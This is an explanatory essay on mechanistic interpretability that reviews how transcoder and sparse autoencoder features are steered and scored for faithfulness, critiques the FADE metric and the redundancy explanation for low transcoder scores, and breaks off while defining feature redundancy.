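# Measuring faithfulness by steering features, and why single features often have small effects

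## Features, steering and the meanings of faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output, in terms that a person can follow. In language models, researchers usually split the model's internal activity into thousands of "features" and write a short description of each one, such as "names of rivers". Each description is a guess, and one way to check it is to turn the feature up while the model produces text and see whether more river names appear. Researchers call this steering, and they call a description faithful when it correctly predicts how steering changes the text.

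In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) scored descriptions of transcoder features, a common kind of feature, in three small language models. Faithfulness was low in every experiment, including for the existing descriptions they used as a baseline. They attributed this to redundancy, because changing one part of the model does little when other parts carry the same information. They suggested that tests on groups of features, or on whole circuits, might be more trustworthy. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Scores would also be low if the steering were too weak, if the feature responded to something in the text without affecting the output, or if later parts of the model compensated for the change.

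Telling these apart takes some machinery, and some care with the word "faithful", which interpretability researchers use for at least four different properties.

### The residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Inside, it keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer roughly as follows, where $x$ is a token's vector on entry and $h$ runs over the attention heads:

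$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention term also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. Each part of a layer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model used in much of this research, has 26 layers, so the vector after the last layer is the starting vector plus 52 contributions, two from each layer.

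### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single neuron in an MLP tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Instead of studying single neurons, researchers therefore train a second network alongside the model to rewrite a dense vector as a short list of active features. The full set of features learned for one place in the model is called a dictionary.

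The best-known dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which encodes a vector $x$ and then decodes it back to an approximation of the same vector. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $a$ is much longer than $x$, often at least 32 times as long, but nearly all its entries are zero on any given token. Each entry is the activation of one feature. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's decoder direction, the vector it contributes when active. The function $\sigma$ keeps activations from going negative.

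A transcoder has almost the same equations and a different target. It encodes the input of an MLP and decodes to the output of that MLP:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{mid}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x_{\text{mid}}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Dunefsky and colleagues train the transcoder to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}) - \text{TC}(x_{\text{mid}})\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

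The squared term penalises differences from the real MLP. The other term penalises activation, which keeps the number of active features small, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature contributes to the approximated outputs of its own layer's MLP and every later MLP, with a separate decoder direction for each MLP. The transcoder therefore approximates each MLP's output as a sum over features from that layer and all earlier layers.

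The reason for bothering with transcoders is that they make connections between features easy to read. An MLP is nonlinear, so the influence of a feature before it on a feature after it changes with every input. A transcoder stands in for the whole MLP, and the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one on the same token becomes a simple product:

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $e_j$ the later feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can look it up without running the model at all. (Routes through attention need further terms.)

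Features depend on this training as much as on the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, identical except for their random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, roughly 30% of the features in one had a close match in the other. With about a million features, roughly 2% did, though these accounted for 14% of all feature activations. If a feature has no match in another training run, someone steering it may be steering something that the model does not use as a unit.

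### Where the dictionary sits

An SAE on the residual stream describes everything the model has accumulated up to that point, while a transcoder feature describes part of what a single MLP adds. This difference matters a great deal for steering, but the equations don't show it.

Suppose the MLPs at layers 3, 7 and 12 of a 26-layer model each add something meaning "France" to a token's vector. A residual-stream SAE at layer 20 receives the total, so if it has a feature for France, turning that feature down can remove all three contributions at once. A transcoder feature for France at layer 12 covers only that layer's contribution, so turning it down leaves those from layers 3 and 7 in place.

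This contrast is about location, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues are slightly misleading when they draw it as one between SAEs and transcoders. Researchers can train an SAE on any vector, including the output of an MLP, and an SAE trained there has the transcoder's limitation that its features add up to only one layer's contribution. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, make the role of location easy to see by writing a single pair of equations for all these dictionaries, with one location for the input and another for the target.

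The training objective still affects which directions a dictionary contains. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares an SAE on MLP outputs with a transcoder at the same place, in a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's decoder directions were closer to those vectors, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the SAE's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) A transcoder may well find better directions than an SAE on MLP outputs, but both still describe only one layer's contribution.

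### Steering, ablation and the logit lens

To steer a transcoder feature, an experimenter runs the model as usual, computes the activations $z$, changes one or more of them to get $z'$, and adds the difference to the MLP's real output. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) gives the added term as $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$. If only feature $i$ changes, this reduces to

$$(z'_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

Steering one transcoder feature at one layer always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Steering methods differ in how they choose the multiple.

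One method is to scale the activation by a steering factor $M$, which adds $(M-1)\,z_i\,d_i$. Ameisen and colleagues often use $M=-1$, which flips the sign of each activation. Scaling has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive, so it can only test a feature in text that already activates it. Clamping sets the activation to a chosen value, regardless of its original value. For example, Hanna and colleagues fix one layer-8 feature at 5.0 on a single token of a prompt about Michael Jordan. A third method is to add a fixed amount of the decoder direction. Arad and colleagues do this with SAE features, raising the chosen activation by $s \cdot a_{\max}$, where $s$ is the steering factor and $a_{\max}$ is the largest activation in the dictionary on that prompt. Clamping and adding both work on text unrelated to the feature.

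In the SAE version that Arad and colleagues describe, the decoder's output replaces the original vector, so the model continues from $\hat{x} + s\,a_{\max} d_i$ instead of $x + s\,a_{\max} d_i$. The steered run then differs from a normal run by the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the intended push. Adding only the steering term to the original vector, as in the transcoder recipe above, avoids the reconstruction error.

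Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model loses. Experimenters can set the component to zero (for a feature, the same as scaling with $M=0$), to its average over many texts, or to the value it takes on some other input. Ablating a feature tests what the model was relying on it for, whereas steering it upward tests what it can do. If several components supply the same information, removing one may change nothing, but a large enough addition might still have a visible effect.

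The logit lens is a shortcut that needs no intervention. At the end of its computation the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from somewhere in the middle. It also works on a decoder direction:

$$\ell(d_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

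LN is the normalisation. The highest-scoring tokens are those the feature would promote if its decoder direction were passed straight to the output. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20 and treat them as a faithful account of the feature's role. That seems generous for early layers, since the calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output. They acknowledge the concern that the lens is hard to interpret in early layers, but they also find features with coherent token lists as early as layers 0 and 1.

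### Where descriptions come from

Most descriptions of a feature start from text that activates it. Researchers run the model over a large collection of text, record the feature's activation on every token, and pick out the passages where it is highest. A person then reads these passages and looks for a pattern. Doing this by hand is not feasible for tens of thousands of features, so automated pipelines give the passages, with the activation on each token, to a large language model and ask it to describe the pattern in a sentence or two.

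Judged this way, transcoder features are no harder to describe than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the inputs of the same MLP, shuffled them, and looked for a pattern in the text that activated each one, without knowing which kind it was. They found a pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Such a pattern is evidence about the feature's input, but the method doesn't test whether the feature makes the model write about the same thing.

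Interpreting a feature from the inputs that activate it can go wrong even in simple cases. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but at first they took it to be a feature for sums ending in 5. The mistake was natural, because the passages that activated the feature were often followed by such sums. They caught it because arithmetic is regular enough to plot a feature's activation over every two-digit sum, which no one can do for a concept like "sarcasm" or "harmful requests".

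Some descriptions are based on other evidence. Golimblevskaia and colleagues, for instance, derive one type directly from the weights, combining tokens that activate the feature with tokens that its decoder direction promotes. Such a description includes an explicit claim about the output, which a steering test can support or contradict.

### Four meanings of "faithfulness"

The low transcoder scores are for description faithfulness, which is how far steering a feature moves the model's output towards the concept in the feature's description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues measure it with FADE, a scoring framework that uses a language model as judge.

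A steering test changes features from the dictionary but measures the original model's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about a well-known experiment in which researchers swapped a "Texas" feature for a "California" one, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The result is evidence about the original model. It does not require the dictionary to be a good substitute for anything, because an experimenter can add any vector to the residual stream and observe the effect.

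Faithfulness of a dictionary means something else: how well the dictionary does the job of the layer it was trained on. In 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues measured it by taking out one MLP, putting the transcoder in its place, and recording how much worse the model became at predicting the next token:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{with transcoder}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

This is the replacement loss, and lower is better. (Their "faithfulness loss" is a different quantity, the squared error in the training objective.) They trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them about as good as SAEs or better. Replacing every MLP at once is much harder, since errors accumulate from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts,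 after they had removed the easy ones.

Squared error and replacement loss can also rank methods differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a single linear correction on top. This reconstructed the MLP outputs considerably less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. Apparently, some of what transcoders reconstruct accurately makes no difference to the predictions.

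Neither measure tests whether the dictionary responds to a change as the real layer does, which Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. For a given prompt, they add a correction to the replacement model equal to its exact error at each layer. This guarantees that its outputs on that prompt match the original model's, so any measure of replacement loss would be zero even if the mechanisms differed. To compare the mechanisms, they perturbed both models in the same way and measured the effects. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared derivatives instead and found much weaker agreement between transcoders and MLPs.

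*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, has a cleaner example, because the true mechanism is known. Its toy model has two layers and four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1. The model computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer computes the two differences, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. According to a longer post on the same work, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and supplied the final answer directly. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the answer in the real model, but the replacement has no such connection.

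One reader of the post objected that this only matters if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that two procedures can agree on every input and still be different, as with two ways of multiplying. This disagreement matters less for steering, because steering is a kind of unfamiliar input. It puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce, so a dictionary with the wrong mechanism could easily mispredict the result.

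Finally, circuit faithfulness is the share of some behaviour that remains when the experimenter lets only a chosen set of components work normally and ablates the rest. A high share shows that the set is enough for the behaviour, or nearly enough, but not that anyone has described its components correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that a circuit found in a replacement model explains the original model only as far as the replacement is faithful. Problems with the dictionary can therefore carry over to circuit faithfulness.

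The meanings of faithfulness can differ greatly for the same feature. Suppose a layer-12 transcoder has a feature that is active on names of rivers and has the description "rivers". The prompt is "The Rhône flows into the", and the model answers "Mediterranean". The feature's decoder direction helps later attention heads retrieve facts about the river named in the text.

When the feature is steered on a neutral prompt such as "Last week I went to", the model still writes about the dentist, because the prompt mentions no river to retrieve facts about. Description faithfulness is therefore close to zero. Yet the transcoder predicts the MLP's output well, and deleting the feature makes the replacement loss worse on text about rivers, so the feature contributes there. Shifting the MLP's input towards "Rhône" changes the transcoder's output in step with the MLP's. A circuit of 60 features that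 includes this one keeps 85% of the model's preference for "Mediterranean" over "Atlantic". Without the feature, the circuit still keeps 83%, because features in layers 11 and 13 supply nearly the same information. Since the circuit passes its test with or without the feature, its score is poor evidence about any one member.

A slightly different example reverses the results. Suppose the feature's decoder direction promotes the token "river", so that strong steering fills the text with rivers and the description scores well. The real MLP makes that contribution in response to geographical cues elsewhere in the sentence, which attention has brought in, but the transcoder relies only on the river's name. In ordinary text the name and the other cues nearly always occur together, so the replacement loss stays low. If an experimenter changes the name and leaves the other cues in place, the transcoder's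 output changes but the MLP's hardly does. Steering alone would not reveal this mismatch, because it sets the feature's activation directly, bypassing whatever normally determines it.

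## Scoring a description by steering its feature

The low transcoder scores come from FADE, a procedure that scores a steering experiment from 0 to 1. When most scores are close to zero, small choices in the procedure can affect them as much as the features themselves do.

### From steered text to a number

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o mini as the judge model in most of its experiments. It also needs a large supply of ordinary text, for which it uses single sentences from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code.

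Suppose the description is "names of rivers". The experimenters draw 50 random sentences, and the model continues each one for 30 tokens while they steer the feature at each of seven factors: −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. For an SAE feature, the factor multiplies the largest activation the feature reached anywhere in the text collection, so a factor of 1 sets the feature to that maximum and a factor of 0 switches it off. For an MLP neuron, the factor multiplies the neuron's existing activation. The judge then rates how strongly each continuation expresses the concept. Rivers mentioned in the original sentence don't count.

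Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the list of seven shares, one for each factor, of continuations that express the concept, and let $R_0$ be the share at factor zero. The score is

$$\text{Faithfulness}(\mathbf{R}) = \frac{\max(\max(\mathbf{R}) - R_0,\; 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

The numerator is the largest increase, at any factor, in the share of continuations that mention the concept, compared with the share when the feature is off. The denominator is the largest increase possible, so a feature scores 1 if every continuation mentions the concept at some factor. If 1 continuation in 50 mentions a river with the feature off, and 5 in 50 do at the best factor, then $R_0 = 0.02$, the best rate is 0.10, and the score is $0.08/0.98$, or about 0.08.

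For a rare concept, one extra mention in 50 continuations raises the score by about 0.02. An average score of 0.02 for a layer therefore means about one extra mention per feature, and only in the best of the seven runs.

FADE has three other metrics, which concern the text that activates a feature. For Clarity, the judge writes text based on the description, and the metric measures how reliably that text activates the feature more strongly than ordinary text does. Responsiveness uses only ordinary text and measures how reliably passages that the judge rates as clearly expressing the concept activate the feature more strongly than passages it rates as lacking the concept. Purity measures how rarely unrelated text activates the feature as strongly as text about the concept does. A description can score well on one metric and badly on another, as in Puri and colleagues' example of a feature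 for the expression "under someone's belt" with the description "belt". Most sentences about belts don't activate the feature, so the description has low Clarity, although its Responsiveness and Purity are high.

Steering takes the most compute of any step in the evaluation, so Puri and colleagues skip it unless both Clarity and Responsiveness reach 0.5. They don't say whether a skipped feature counts as a zero in the average faithfulness or is left out.

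### Neurons, SAE features and the choice of words

For each experiment, Puri and colleagues took 1,000 random features from a single layer. MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B had almost no measurable effect, with average faithfulness of 0.009 at layer 3, 0.016 at layer 12, 0.011 at layer 20 and 0.025 at layer 25. SAE features scored much higher at layer 20, where those from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, averaged 0.17 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.15 for one with about 65,000.

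SAE features may well have more influence than neurons, but the two were steered differently. A neuron's activation on a random sentence may be tiny, and multiplying it by fifty can still leave it small. SAE features were steered with a multiple of their maximum activation, regardless of the text. These SAEs also sit on the residual stream, while a neuron belongs to one MLP.

The wording of the description also affects the score. In a separate comparison on the 16,000-feature SAE, descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from strongly activating passages scored 0.21, as did the existing descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. Puri and colleagues also tried a much cruder description, a list of the ten tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder direction. These lists scored higher, at 0.29, but did worse on Clarity (0.38, against 0.57 for the GPT-4o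 mini descriptions), as expected, since they contain no information about what activates the feature.

Steering one feature makes the model produce words related to trouble. GPT-4o mini, working from passages that activate the feature, wrote a description about the words "into" and "trouble" in situations that lead to a problem. Two cruder methods gave the single word "trouble" and a list that begins "troubles, difficulties, problems", and both scored considerably higher on faithfulness than GPT-4o mini's description. A low score can therefore mean that the feature has a clear effect but the description fails to name it.

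When Puri and colleagues gave the explaining model 20 worked examples instead of none, Clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61, but faithfulness barely changed, going from 0.17 to 0.16. Faithfulness was lower with a very weak explaining model, averaging 0.10 for descriptions by Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model they tried.

The gap between 0.29 and 0.21 is less certain than it looks. Fewer of the token lists would have passed the Clarity threshold, so if skipped features are left out, the two averages cover different features. The score for the GPT-4o mini descriptions is also 0.17 in one table of the paper and 0.21 in another, a difference half the size of the gap, although the other three metrics are identical. The "trouble" feature is better evidence that wording matters, because the feature stays the same while the wording changes.

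### Ten layers of transcoder features

Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran the same evaluation on transcoder features at ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, with about 250 features per layer, to compare ways of writing descriptions. Their weight-based method, WeightLens, can include or leave out the promoted tokens in its descriptions. CircuitLens works from text. It picks out the earlier tokens that activated the feature through attention heads, and can also pick out the generated tokens that the feature influenced. It then passes only those fragments to a language model to describe.

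They evaluated the two methods separately, each against the same baselines. One baseline is MaxAct*, the method of Puri and colleagues that describes a feature from strongly activating passages. These are average faithfulness scores from both evaluations:

| Layer | WeightLens with promoted tokens | MaxAct* (WeightLens evaluation) | CircuitLens with output tokens | MaxAct* (CircuitLens evaluation) |
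|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 23 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

(The CircuitLens column is for the version that used the larger of two text collections.)

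Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a rise in the later layers, but most of it comes from layer 25 in one of the two evaluations. Scores in the other layers are uneven, with layer 4 about as high as layer 18. A higher score at layer 25 would make sense because it is the model's last layer, so its features add directly to the vector that the model turns into logits. But the same MaxAct* method scores 0.11 there in the first evaluation and 0.06 in the second. Its Clarity also differs, at 0.49 and 0.36, which suggests that the two evaluations used different samples of features. If so, the choice of sample can move a layer's average by 0.05, which is as large as most of the averages.

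There is some evidence that bad descriptions don't explain these low scores, although they did lower the scores of SAE features. Adding the promoted tokens to the WeightLens descriptions changed the score by at most 0.01 at any layer, whereas for SAE features a bare list of promoted tokens beat the alternatives by 0.08. The comparison is imperfect because the WeightLens descriptions also kept the activating tokens, which might have made the concept less clear to the judge. A description made only of promoted tokens would be a better test, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues did not include one.

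Features that failed the Clarity or Responsiveness threshold could also have lowered average faithfulness, if they were skipped and counted as zeros. But at layer 15, CircuitLens descriptions averaged 0.79 on Clarity and 0.92 on Responsiveness, so most features there should have passed both thresholds. Average faithfulness at that layer was still 0.02.

Transcoder features score several times lower than residual-stream SAE features. MaxAct* descriptions averaged 0.17 or 0.21 for SAE features at layer 20. For transcoder features, they averaged 0.05 at layer 18 and between 0.02 and 0.03 at layer 21, the nearest layers. The gap is probably too large to be sampling noise, but it is hard to attribute to any one cause. The samples, the layers and the place where the feature acts all differ, and the steering strength may differ too. If FADE multiplies each feature's own largest activation, as it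 does for SAE features, a factor of 10 can add a long vector for one dictionary and a short one for another. Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't list the factors they used, so weaker steering and redundancy could explain the gap equally well.

MLP neurons are arguably a fairer comparison for transcoder features, since both contribute to the output of a single MLP. The neurons averaged between 0.01 and 0.03 in the earlier work, so transcoder features do about as well or slightly better, which makes the SAE features the exception.

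### Comparing steered text with controls

FADE can miss a feature that changes the text only slightly, because the concept must be recognisable in individual continuations. Other tests compare the steered text with control text, which makes smaller changes easier to detect.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use what they call an output-based evaluation. They have the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens each while they clamp the feature at every token. Doing this at four strengths, two positive and two negative, gives 12 short texts. They make two more sets the same way, each with a different randomly chosen feature. The judge receives the description and all three sets and has to pick the set that matches, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

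They choose the strengths so that every feature disturbs the model equally. Their measure is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ in the two cases. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise the clamping value until the average divergence reaches 0.25, and then 0.5, so a feature with a weak effect per unit of activation gets a larger activation.

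With the best descriptions, the judge picked correctly about 66% of the time for residual-stream features and 45–50% for MLP features (both neurons and SAE features). On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, these results are about 0.5 and 0.2, though the rescaled scores still don't measure the same thing as FADE. For some MLP features, the judge did no better than guessing. In GPT-2 small, when given descriptions from activating passages for features of an SAE on the MLP layers, the judge picked the right set 34% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

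Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested no transcoders, but their results are relevant to the low transcoder scores. MLP features did worse than residual-stream features even after the disturbance from steering was matched, so weak steering can't be the whole reason. The matching is only approximate, because they calibrated it on a single next token and then judged much longer texts. They suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because each MLP changes the residual stream gradually. That explains why an MLP feature would need a larger activation to reach the same divergence, but it is less clear why the resulting text still matches the description less often.

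Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, propose a test they call intervention scoring. It also compares steered text with control text, but no judge has to choose between them. For each prompt, the model writes one text $g$ normally and one text $i$ with the feature steered. A second language model, the scorer, then computes how probable the description $z$ is after each text. Averaged over prompts, the score is

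$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

If the log-probability of "names of rivers" is −20 after the normal text and −17 after the steered text, that prompt contributes 3, meaning steering made the description about 20 times more probable. A hint of water or geography can raise the score even if the steered text mentions no river.

The score has no upper limit, and a strong enough intervention can make any feature look easy to describe, because the model then produces the same words after every prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at a fixed intervention strength, which they measure with the same KL divergence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adopted this idea from them.

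According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues also found that the intervention score correlates negatively with several scores for how well a description fits the feature's inputs. FADE may therefore leave out many of the features whose effects are easiest to describe, because it steers only features that do well on Clarity and Responsiveness.

### Chance hits, broken text and suppressed concepts

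A FADE score is biased upward because it uses the highest of several noisy rates. Suppose steering has no effect, so each continuation has the same small chance of mentioning the concept at every factor. The number of mentions in 50 continuations will still vary from run to run, and the highest of the seven counts will often exceed the count at factor zero. If the runs are independent, the expected score is about 0.005 for a concept that appears in 1 in 1,000 continuations, about 0.03 for 1 in 50, and about 0.06 for 1 in 10. The real bias is probably smaller, because all seven runs continue the same sentences and chance mentions will tend to coincide.

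Even so, this range covers most of the transcoder averages. The neuron results help narrow it, because neurons averaged as little as 0.009 with the same number of factors and continuations, so chance is unlikely to have contributed more than about 0.01 there. If the concepts in transcoder descriptions are about as common as those in neuron descriptions, the averages of 0.01 to 0.02 at layers 7 to 15 could be almost entirely noise. The averages of 0.05 and 0.06 at layers 4 and 18 are more likely to include some real steering. An average of 0.05 could come from one feature in twenty that steers perfectly and nineteen that do nothing, or from a slight effect in all of them.

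The problem is worse for descriptions of common concepts, such as the word "is". Puri and colleagues assume that concepts are rare in ordinary text. If a concept appears in 90% of continuations with the feature off, the denominator is only 0.1, and each extra mention adds 0.2 to the score. Under the same assumptions as before, a feature with no effect would score about 0.45 on average. A few such descriptions could noticeably raise a layer's average.

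The score also rewards broken text. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether steered continuations are grammatical or make sense. If a model writes "river river river" for 30 tokens, it has produced the concept, and the judge can count that as a success. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw similar repetition when they raised the divergence targets from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 1 on 800 features. One feature for buying things made the model repeat "purchase" until the text ended. The evaluation results stayed about the same, so the judge could evidently still score text that no normal model would write. They returned to the lower targets because the higher ones no longer reflected plausible model behavior.

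This flaw makes the low scores for transcoders more striking, since it gives features another way to score well. But broken text can also lower a score. If a factor of 50 produces random characters, the judge finds no concept in them and the run is wasted. FADE tests no factors between 1 and 10, so a feature that works well at 4 but breaks the text at 10 could score close to zero.

Several newer evaluations judge the fluency of the text separately from its content. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the judge sorts each answer as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses a separate 0–3 scale, on which loops, gibberish and sudden changes of language score 0. The instructions tell the judge to ignore profanity and tone, so that it won't mark down an angry but fluent answer.

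Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the score also misses features that suppress a concept. Suppose a feature makes the model avoid naming rivers. Rivers appear in 2% of continuations with the feature off and in none with it on. The difference is negative, so the score is zero. Negative steering factors partly solve this, since reversing the feature might bring rivers back, but only if something else in the model was already promoting them. Negative factors can also produce scores that are hard to justify. An SAE feature's activation is never negative in normal use, yet a feature that produces rivers only at a factor of −50 would score as well as one that produces them at 1. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also don't distinguish between promoting and suppressing a concept. Half of the texts they show the judge come from negative clamping, which may make the matching set harder to recognise.

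### How far to trust the judge

All of this assumes that the judge's ratings are accurate. Puri and colleagues compared ratings from GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o on ordinary text. The two agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it, but only 45% of those it rated as partly containing it. Their published prompt for rating text includes an instruction to choose the lower rating when unsure. If they used the same prompt for steered text, it would tend to lower the scores of features with mild or indirect effects. They also warn that a judge may be biased towards English. For example, it might label a feature for a concept in English with the concept alone, but include the language's name when the concept is in another language.

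False alarms matter more for rare concepts. If the judge wrongly finds rivers in 2% of continuations at every factor, subtracting $R_0$ removes the error on average. But the number of false alarms still varies by chance from run to run, and taking the maximum turns that variation into a higher score, just as it does with real mentions.

Checks against people have been fairly reassuring. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave three graduate students the same matching task for 100 features, and a statistical test supported using the judge in their place. The judge did better than the students, perhaps because the task involves spotting faint patterns across dozens of short texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues still call the evaluation "fairly noisy". In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a judge that looked for the effects of steering found 98% of the cases that a human annotator had marked, and about 10% of the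 cases it reported were wrong. The judge in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* agreed with a human on 94% of labels. The judges and their instructions differ, so these figures don't carry over to FADE. High overall agreement also doesn't rule out a judge that favours some steering methods more than people would. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) raises this possibility about AxBench, a steering benchmark.

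Better controls would be more informative than further checks on the judge. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses a control that FADE lacks. For each prompt, its judge rates three unlabeled texts in shuffled order: one from the unmodified model, one with the feature steered, and one with a random direction of the same length added. If a concept appears as often with the random direction as with the feature, the feature isn't responsible for it. An experimenter using FADE could do something similar by steering an unrelated feature and scoring the text against the original description. The average of these scores would show how much of a layer's 0.02 is due to chance.

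A low score also needs a positive control, a case where the score should be high. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) makes this argument for a different measure, which tests methods for ranking SAE features by importance. A result near zero on that measure could mean that the ranking method has failed or that the test is insensitive. The paper proposes editing sentences in ways that have a known effect, such as deleting the only word that carries sentiment, and first checking that the model's output moves in the expected direction.

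For transcoders, the equivalent would be to add a vector that is known to make the model write about rivers, at the same MLP and with the same length as a steered feature's contribution. If FADE gave that vector a high score, the features' low scores would be due to the features or their descriptions. If the vector also scored 0.02, we could not expect any single feature to score much higher under those conditions. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report neither kind of control.

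## The argument from redundancy

Golimblevskaia and colleagues explain their low scores by saying that steering one transcoder feature "rarely produces large effects due to model's redundancy". In their limitations, they instead blame "high feature redundancy" and the differences between transcoders and SAEs on the residual stream. The two phrases may refer to different things. A model is redundant if several of its parts do the same job, whereas a dictionary is redundant if training produced several features for something the model does only once. Another dictionary for the same model might not have that redundancy.

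Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A transcoder feature writes only part of the output of one MLP.
2. Other components write the same information to the residual stream.
3. Changing one feature therefore leaves the model's output nearly as it was.
4. Researchers should therefore steer groups of features, or whole circuits, and score those instead.

The claim about transcoder features is true by construction, but the one about other components is empirical. Golimblevskaia and colleagues never measured how many other features carry the same information as a steered feature, and they did not score any group or circuit.

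The inference in the middle depends on what "changing" means. If three parts of a model supply the same information, removing one should have little effect. But turning one up could still have a large effect, and FADE mostly rewards turning features up.

### What counts as a duplicate

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists several ways to compare two features, by their decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output, or natural-language explanations. Two features can match on one of these and differ on the rest, so the redundancy argument needs a definition of redundancy strict enough to support it.

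Take two features in the same dictionary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, count them as redundant if their decoder directions nearly coincide:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|} \ge 0.7$$

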